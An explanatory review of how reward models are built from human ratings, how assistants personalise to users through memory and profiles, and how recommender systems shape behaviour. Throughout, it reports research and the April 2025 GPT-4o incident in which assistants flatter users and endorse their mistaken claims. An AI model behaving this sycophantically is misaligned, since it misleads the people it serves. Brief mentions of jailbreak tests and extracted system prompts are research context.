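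### Who the raters are and what they judge

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers chose people who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they spotted harmful answers.

The contractors had to work out what the person who wrote the request wanted and consider whether each answer was true and whether it could do harm. When these aims conflicted, the team gave priority to helpfulness during training but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed instructions could therefore prefer one of two answers during training and the other in the final evaluation, even if her values hadn't changed.

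A rater in Rosa's position is paid to judge what a stranger probably wanted, under instructions that researchers wrote, and she can't see how the stranger will use the answer. The requests weren't a neutral sample either, because they came mainly from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Because of cost, the team usually had only one contractor judge each pair, so for most pairs it couldn't see whether people disagreed. These details describe one company's project in 2022, and other developers may recruit and instruct raters differently.

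### Preferences that form when someone asks

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that Rosa already has a preference between the two answers and reports it with some random error. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is often wrong, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

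In other cases, people do care about the subject but work out a preference only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the *construction of preference*. People build a judgement from whatever considerations come to mind, so small changes in the question can alter the result. They respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. Some people choose one option over another in a direct comparison, then give the rejected option a higher score on a numerical scale.

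In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, someone asked a chatbot whether Kanye West was a good role model, and it declined to take a side. One rater gave this answer 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The rater could have seen the answer as balanced or as evasive, and may have thought of only one of these each time. Both scores reflect something a person could reasonably care about, but neither reliably predicts what the rater would say next week.

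### Rating similar things twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs rated by the same person if their similarity passed a cutoff of 0.9 for PRISM or 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

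| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

Neither overall rate is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. For PRISM, an appendix to the paper lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same cutoff and a rate of 54.9%, without explaining the difference. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the chatbot's two answers weren't identical, and people can reasonably give different scores to different answers.

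The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. For example, one prompt about a school asked how it recorded grades, and the other asked for pupils' personal details. By the definitions in the appendix, in about 106 pairs of ratings for these four pairs of prompts, the more harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought it should. The headline figure still counts these among its 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings.

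The three pairs with equivalent prompts are better evidence. On these, 71% of ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Large differences were more common for technical prompts (24% for the reactor and 22% for a question about finding weaknesses in software) than for a question about bankers' education (5%). But the software prompts weren't quite equivalent, because only one included a promise not to exploit the weaknesses. The researchers treated a similar reassurance as a real difference in a pair about self-injury.

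The strictest test in PRISM compared scores that the same person gave to the same answer from the same chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of scores that were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in using the scale and one as a real but unsettled view. These labels are interpretations, because the researchers judged whether a preference was plausible partly by its subject matter. A non-attitude can also produce the same scores as an unstable preference. The paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases show that large changes happen but not how often.

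The researchers checked whether their results depended on the cutoffs. Varying the required similarity hardly changed the rates, which stayed near 55% for PRISM and between 36% and 37% for PluriHarms. Counting only differences of at least twice a rater's own standard deviation reduced the rates to 21% and 15%, respectively. A supplementary survey also found sensitivity to wording, but its figure of 13% represents only two of 15 participants. These checks show that the findings don't depend on one choice of cutoff, but the problem of counting reasonable differences as inconsistent remains because the data still contain the same kinds of pairs.

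### Does the noise average out?

Inconsistent ratings do little harm when the errors are random, because they cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, a reward model ranks answers correctly if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. If Rosa picks at random on one comparison in five because she is tired, the better answer will still win more often. Constructed preferences can also be informative on average. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

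Errors that favour one kind of answer don't cancel out as more ratings are collected. If raters tend to prefer confident answers even when the confidence is unjustified, a million more ratings would only measure that bias more precisely. How much averaging helps therefore depends on how much of the inconsistency is systematic.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that much of it is. They compared how much each person's scores varied within a topic, such as harm to children, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. The more variable half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. They report that removing that half reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. An appendix instead lists 17 reversals when only the steadier half votes and 11 when only the more variable half does, with no explanation of how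 these counts produce the percentage.

The measure is also doubtful, because a careful rater who gives low scores to mild requests about animals and high scores to cruel ones will vary a lot within that topic. Some raters classed as inconsistent may be making finer distinctions, and removing them could make the data worse. The link with leniency shows that the variation isn't symmetrical noise, but the lenient raters may still be right.

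Nobody yet knows how much this affects trained models. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train any, and they call it an open question whether filtering or reweighting ratings would improve a reward model. An earlier test by Ouyang and colleagues suggests that the ratings aren't mostly random. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on ratings from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors in those groups and 70% of those made by the group left out. If the ratings had no common pattern, the second figure would have been about 50%. However, the common pattern could include shared biases as well as shared values.

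Developers could investigate this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters to judge 5–8% of items twice, preferably in different sessions. In their example, a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would need 500 extra ratings, adding $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without a view don't have to invent one. Repeated items wouldn't reveal every problem, such as raters interpreting the same question differently. If Rosa always takes "helpful" to mean informative and a colleague always takes it to mean comforting, both will still be consistent.

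### When raters want different things

A reward model usually combines everyone's ratings without recording who gave them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, her circumstances or the instructions she received. Hidden context can distort the combined result even when each rater is consistent.

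Suppose raters compare three answers to the tenant's question. A is an explanation of the law, B is a draft of a polite letter to the landlord, and C is a suggestion to move out. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins if raters compare every pair equally often.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
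|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the law) | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B (the letter) | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| C (moving out) | 0.40 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by this average, giving the same ranking as a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They predict that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do. No set of three scores could match all three comparisons, and more data from the same people wouldn't help.

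B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last, and later sections consider how to combine conflicting preferences. But the developers may not realise they have chosen a voting rule. The result also depends on which answers they include. With only A and B, A would win by 60 to 40. Raters could also manipulate the result, because if the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 0.40 and A would win.

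Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant wastes a little of each well-off student's time, a loss of 1 unit of benefit, and gives each poorer student 20 units. If 80% of students are well-off, the average gain from mentioning it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per student, yet 80% of raters would choose the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't identify the option with the highest average benefit when context, such as family income, is hidden. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help in this case, but could be dangerous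 if a few people had extreme preferences for something harmful.

Giving raters different instructions can have the same effect as using different raters. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, and the model trained on harmlessness did so in 4%. However, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The combined model picked the more helpful answer 68% of the time but still scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of jailbreaks.

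To expose such conflicts, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that some raters would love and others would reject gets a wide range. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13% in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly, to 66%. They tested how the reward models scored existing answers, but did not train an assistant with them. The method can reveal disagreement among raters without recording who they are, but judging answers by the bottom of the range would also penalise useful answers that divide opinion for other reasons.

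### What a fitted reward can support

A reward model can predict, imperfectly, which of two answers similar raters would choose under similar instructions. This is enough to improve an assistant by those raters' standards. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had not produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

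Like Daniel's utilities, the scores have no fixed zero, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the zero can differ for each request. The scores therefore don't measure amounts of benefit. If an answer about rent scores 3 and an answer about grief scores 1, this doesn't show that the first did more good.

Even for a single request, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably raters choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one misspells a word. Nearly every rater will choose the one with the correct spelling, so the gap will be large, although the mistake harms nobody. If one answer instead gives a dangerous dose and few raters notice, the gap will be small. Raters may also reward *sycophancy* (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy) because it is pleasant to read.

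A measure of welfare would also have to include people who never rate anything. If the tenant learns that the rent increase is illegal, her neighbours may gain and her landlord may lose. Whether the advice was good for the tenant depends on what happened after she followed it, such as whether she kept her home. Rosa had to choose before anyone could know that.

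## How do AI assistants model individual users, and what goes wrong?

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked for it, yet people who type the same question often want different answers. One user, Omar, might be a 68-year-old retired bus driver who likes short replies, doesn't eat meat and believes that antibiotics cure flu. An assistant that adapts to him can model him in three ways, which one product can combine. It can keep written notes about him, or infer from his choices what type of user he resembles. It may also represent his traits inside its network as it processes his words, whether or not anyone designed it to.

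### Written profiles and memory

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the usual memory system as three functions:

M = Extract(D)

R(q) = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R(q))

Here D is the user's past conversations, M is the memory store, q is a new request, R(q) is the set of memories the system retrieves for q, and y is the language model G's answer.

Suppose Omar mentions, while chatting about dinner, that he gave up meat years ago. A language model reads the conversation and saves a line such as "User is vegetarian". Weeks later he asks for a recipe for six guests. The system turns his request and each saved line into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It picks the saved lines closest to his request and puts them before his question, usually as bullet points. This lengthens the prompt without changing the model,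 so Omar could in principle read, correct or delete the saved lines.

Many products skip the retrieval step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial assistants usually seem to put a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation, based on prompts that users have extracted from them. The note about Omar's diet would then be included when he asked about his pension.

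### Inferring a type of user from a few choices

A user may keep choosing short answers without ever saying they like them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar et al., 2024) treats this as a problem of inferring a hidden variable, z, that describes the user and affects which answers they prefer.

In the simplest case, z has two values. Suppose half of all users are "brief" types, who pick the shorter of two answers with probability 0.8, and the other half pick it with probability 0.3. Omar picks the shorter answer twice. By Bayes' rule:

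P(brief type | two short choices) = (0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.32 / 0.365 ≈ 0.88

The system now gives a probability of 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74, that he will pick the shorter answer next time. If he picks the longer one instead, the probability that he is a brief type falls to 0.67. The calculation assumes that each choice depends only on his type. But if his first two questions were about bus times, almost anyone would have wanted a short answer, so the system should have learned very little about his type from those choices.

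Real users don't fall into two types, so z is a list of numbers and a neural network replaces the sum. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the steps. A language model turns each pair of answers the user has compared into embeddings, with a label for the one the user preferred. Another network combines all the pairs and produces a mean for z, which is the best guess, and a variance, which measures how uncertain that guess is. The reward model takes z as an extra input, and developers train the whole system to predict other choices by the same person. The system can also use its uncertainty to select the most informative comparisons. It can skip a pair on which both types would choose alike, because Omar's choice wouldn't help distinguish between them.

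Poddar and colleagues report results 10–25% better than earlier methods in three simulated robotics settings and two language tasks. They acknowledge that users' choices don't determine the scale of the rewards, as with Leila's two routes to work, so the system can't tell whether Omar cares more about brevity than his neighbour does.

Several later systems build each user's reward from shared parts:

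r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

The functions φ are the same for everybody, and only the weights, w, are specific to Omar. To add a new user, the system therefore has to estimate only a few weights instead of a whole network. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a probability distribution over these weights from a small set of choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a model to be easy to adapt from a handful of examples. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) feeds z directly into the model that writes the answers, so that the model behaves differently for different users without any description of them in the prompt. *SynthesizeMe* instead turns the user's choices into a written persona, which has the advantage that the user could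 read it.

### The impression inside the network

An assistant with no memory and no personalised reward model may still represent its user. If Omar mentions his grandchildren and his bus pass, the numbers passing through the network may come to encode that he is probably over 60. Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on the network's internal activity. They collect conversations with users whose age is known, record the activity, h, and fit weights so that

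P(over 60) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is high for the older users and low for the rest. They then test it on conversations it hasn't met.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of LLaMA 2, an open chat model. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also shifted the model's internal activity in the direction the probe associated with, say, more education, and found that the answers changed. Their prototype displayed the four estimates beside the chat and let users alter them. The 19 people who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. The study was small, the model is old, and four demographic labels reveal little about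 a person's values. But the dashboard showed users guesses that a list of saved memories would leave out, and users can't delete a guess they don't know the system has made.

### How well do these systems predict what someone wants?

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested existing reward models on individual users' preferences, using a test designed to be difficult. The best model was 75.94% accurate.

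Results for methods that learn from a user's choices need careful interpretation because many of the users are artificial. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks. Two construct their users from different dimensions of answer quality, and the third simulates them by combining existing reward models in different proportions. A system that does well on these benchmarks has recovered a rule that a researcher wrote. Data from real people are more limited. *One Adapts to Any* uses 1,287 participants from PRISM, but each had only about six conversations. Its other dataset has about 3,750 labelled pairs per person but only 40 people. *PerSPL* (2026) tests new users of the website Chatbot Arena with 12 labelled choices each, which is closer to what a product could expect to collect. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) points out that in many tasks the system has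 a user's history but no record of which answers the user preferred.

Following a user's stated preferences is a separate skill, and models vary widely at it. On 100 *PersistBench* items that required a saved memory, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the time, GPT-5.2 failed 23% and Llama 4 Maverick failed 59%. Xiang and colleagues compared seven memory systems with giving the model the entire past dialogue. For a small model, Qwen3-8B, every memory system made personalised answers more accurate, raising accuracy from 46% with the full dialogue to as much as 55%. For the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 60% with the full dialogue, every memory system lowered accuracy. A model that handles long texts well may gain little from a memory system.

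### Where does sycophancy come from?

The best-documented failure of personalisation is sycophancy. It is harder to measure than it seems, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where an assistant endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The team, working at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user, and labelled every claim by how well founded it was. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the experts' verdicts on 93% of 99 examples held back for checking. The team then examined three suspected causes of sycophancy.

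One was human ratings. In two public datasets, the answer raters preferred was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In a third, with raters recruited in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country dataset. So raters in general don't seem to want flattery, but some groups, under some instructions, reward it on the questions where it does harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so they couldn't measure how much of the bias would survive training.

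The second possible cause of sycophancy was the automated judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a human. The researchers had Claude Opus write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with guides that emphasised each value and, separately, with guides that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second, and it was higher with the first set for all 20 values. The rate with a neutral judge was 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only two percentage points. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to produce the effect, and 20 chosen at random gave differences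 in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant marking instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The third was personalisation, which had the largest effect. Fourteen models answered the same messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, from a starting rate of roughly 22%. Every model got worse, but Claude 4.6 Opus did so by only 0.3 points and GPT-4o Mini by 21.4. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics came between the profile and the question, the increase over the starting rate shrank to 2.4 points.

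These users were invented, and the messages were tailored to each of them to elicit misleading answers, so the 6.97 points don't estimate how often assistants mislead real people. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the absolute level. The very small effect on Claude 4.6 Opus suggests that a model can use a profile without deferring to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

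The most public case came from training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas and endorsing worrying decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

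This is the company's own diagnosis, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. It fits the weak bias in the rating data better than one might expect, because a slight bias in the reward can become a noticeable habit with enough training. In the experiment with automated judges, the gap between the two sets of models grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to almost 3 after a thousand.

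### What gets lost when a system takes notes

Suppose Omar tells an assistant that antibiotics cure flu, and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses. A memory system that extracts facts about the *user* may save only "User believes antibiotics cure flu". When Omar asks about treatment a month later, the prompt then includes his misconception without the correction.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with a benchmark called MIST. They took 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree, and generated a conversation for each in which a simulated user voiced a plausible mistake. They then asked a model each question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with notes on the conversation made by one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the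 user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The user said the same things in every row, so the notes must account for most of the difference. On the moral dilemmas, Mem0 reduced each conversation to 1.3 memories on average, or about 47 tokens. Its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, arguing back lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, because the admission came from the user and so went into the notes.

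The columns should be compared with some caution, because a belief about viruses is true or false, whereas a system for modelling values is supposed to record the moral norms a user expresses. When asked which action is right, GPT-5.2 erred by using one person's norm as evidence about the answer, although the norm was evidence only about that person.

The same mechanism can help. When the simulated user was right and the model had been wrong, notes from the three systems led it to the correct answer in 38–43% of the science cases and 72–87% of the moral ones. The model seems to follow its notes whether they lead to a right or a wrong answer, so their accuracy is very important.

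### A preference in the wrong place

An assistant can record a user's preference accurately but apply it where it doesn't fit. Omar likes short replies, but if he asks for a report for his residents' association, the other members may need the details. Xiang and colleagues included such cases in their benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly applied the user's preference in 17% of cases when given the full past dialogue, and in 15–22% when using the various memory systems. Qwen3-8B did so in 25% of cases with the full dialogue and 57% with one of the memory systems. Assistants can also fail when a preference changes. With one system, Qwen3-8B received both the old and new versions of a changed preference in nearly 99% of cases, but it answered correctly in only 24% of those.

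Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 requests where memories from another part of the user's life were irrelevant, and on 200 where a saved belief might sway an answer that should be objective. The median model failed 53% of the first group and almost 98% of the second. The method pushes these rates up, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and they counted an item as failed if even one of three answers was bad. Under that rule, a model that went wrong in half its answers, independently each time, would fail 87.5% of items. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating everyday risk. The models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 bringing in irrelevant memories on 4% of items and Grok 4 on 86%.

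*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions about 20 users to measure irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. Adding memory lowered the models' combined scores by 26% to 61%. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant personal remarks on questions unrelated to the user's interests, such as the difference between two web protocols. With the memory system Mem0, it scored 48. The memory systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant, and the models gave those memories more than twice as much attention, relative to length, as the question. Attention is a weight that the network gives to each piece of text, and is only a rough guide to what influenced the answer. The repetition score is a less convincing measure of harm, because it falls whenever answers to related questions resemble each other, even if the user would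 want them to. For example, a vegetarian who asks for several dinner ideas would want them all to leave out meat.

Using memories in the wrong context is also a privacy problem, even if no outsider gains access to them. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*, information should move according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Omar might tell an assistant about his depression when he wants support. If the assistant brings this up while he and his daughter are planning a holiday on the same screen, it breaks those norms. In *PersistBench*, the worst combination was memories about education and formative experiences appearing in answers about health.

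### Advice that follows a stereotype

Profiles can also keep useful suggestions from a user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined 100 requests for advice with 50 fictional people. For each request, they pooled the suggestions that models had made to anyone, usually about 20, and had a language model mark those that would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 gave people 87% of the suggestions marked as useful to them when it had no profile, and 34% when it had one.

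Part of this fall may be harmless, since a tailored answer might discuss three options in depth instead of listing fifteen. To look for stereotyping, Wang and colleagues compared groups:

exclusion gap = (share of useful options left out for people with a trait) − (share left out for everyone else)

Suppose weight training would help Omar and a man of 30 equally. If the assistant leaves it out for 60% of older users and 20% of younger ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. The researchers found that omissions varied significantly with gender, age and physical health. This variation is better evidence of stereotyping than the overall fall, because a general tendency towards shorter lists should affect all groups alike. The test still depends on the list of useful options. Human checkers agreed with about 84% of the judgements behind that list, but if the model that made it already treated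 weight training as unsuitable for older people, the test would miss the bias.

Omar would have trouble noticing any of this, because he can't see the suggestions the assistant leaves out. If the assistant referred clumsily to his age, he could notice and object.

### Can designers keep the benefits?

Personalisation does help people. Omar doesn't have to repeat that he is vegetarian, and the assistant can correct its own mistakes with accurate information he gave it last month. Wang and colleagues had people rate how useful the answers were, and found that larger shifts in behaviour didn't bring matching changes in usefulness. They also note that the same habit can be good or bad depending on the setting. Adjusting to someone's mood may comfort a person who wants company, but it is a distraction in an answer about tax. Suppressing memory would therefore remove much of its benefit, and most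 simple remedies remove some of it.

| Remedy | Effect on the failure | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's side in the notes (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall rose to 75.2% |
| Replace the notes with a summary of the conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall rose to 75.7% |
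| Retrieve only memories very similar to the request (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Irrelevant use fell from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failure to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97% |
| Have another model choose the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Irrelevant use fell from 50% to 31%, with sycophancy almost unchanged | Failure rose from 19% to 27% |

The strict similarity filter does very well in every column but the last, which shows that it removed nearly everything. General warnings involve a similar but milder trade-off. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it got much better at following evidence that conflicted with a memory if it had the full dialogue, but its scores for personalised answers fell by 13 to 21 points across the set-ups they tried. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average performance in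 all four set-ups. Hu and colleagues tried five other ways of filtering or condensing memories and found none that greatly reduced over-personalisation without weakening recall.

In Wang and colleagues' test, having Claude Haiku 4.5 first consider whether it needed the personal information raised its score for avoiding irrelevant remarks from 16 to 91 out of 100. This did little to stop its advice from narrowing. The share of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when the model had no personal information. A model can apparently stop mentioning Omar's age but still use it to choose his exercises.

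The two successful remedies in the table improve the notes instead of telling the model to distrust them, but both still have faults. On the moral dilemmas, the model was about twice as likely to adopt the user's error with the summaries as with the whole conversation, and the version tested could not reconcile new information with older summaries. To include the assistant's side, the researchers labelled all the messages as the user's, and the system then often recorded the mistake and its correction as one muddled opinion belonging to the user.

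Bensal and colleagues think a better version would keep both positions and record who held each. Saving other details, such as when Omar said something and what he was doing at the time, could help with the other failures. The store might then hold "Prefers short answers when checking bus times" and "Said in March that antibiotics cure flu; the assistant explained that they don't work on viruses; he didn't reply". If the assistant couldn't tell whether a preference applied to the residents' report, it could ask him. These notes would take more space and contain more information about Omar that someone could misuse, so he would need to be able to read and delete them.

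## What if a system shapes the behaviour it learns from?

Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models treat people's choices as evidence of preferences that exist independently of the system. But a system that people use every day influences what they choose, and over months it may influence what they want. Both effects are easiest to see in *recommender systems*, the programs that select the posts, videos or products each user sees.

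### What a long session reveals

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, share, reply or keep watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten such reactions, including whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Platforms have plenty of data on engagement but very little on how much a post benefits anyone, so they assume that people spend time on what they want.

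In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. They assume that the platform is run only to benefit its users, so in their model the problem comes from misreading behaviour rather than from pursuing profit.

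The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose Hannah opens a video app after dinner. While she is interested, each video gives her reflective self a benefit, v, but costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, there is a probability q that she is still interested. Her impulsive self reacts only to the video in front of her and, with probability p, starts the next one before she has made any decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. On average:

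videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants to watch. The second covers those she watches after losing interest, each of which gives her no benefit and leaves her worse off by W. The table shows the results when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
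| Original selection | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that hold her interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish videos | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish videos | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows raise her average session from five videos to nine, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the videos more moreish, her sessions reach ten videos just as her net benefit falls to zero. After that she stops opening the app, because her reflective self decides whether to visit and expects a visit to leave her worse off. This could explain why people who suddenly delete their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

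Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since a gripping video may also be a better one. If v in this example rose by 0.8 times p, Hannah's net benefit would rise from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 0.5, and then fall. A platform that keeps increasing engagement could therefore do good at first and harm later.

The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate its numbers from real users. It also counts only the reflective self's benefit, which is a value judgement that data can't settle. Someone who thinks idle fun is worth having for its own sake would calculate the net benefit differently. But the main result assumes only that people sometimes keep watching when they would rather have stopped, which is hard to dispute. Hyperbolic discounting is one possible cause.

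### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they would have chosen for themselves. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

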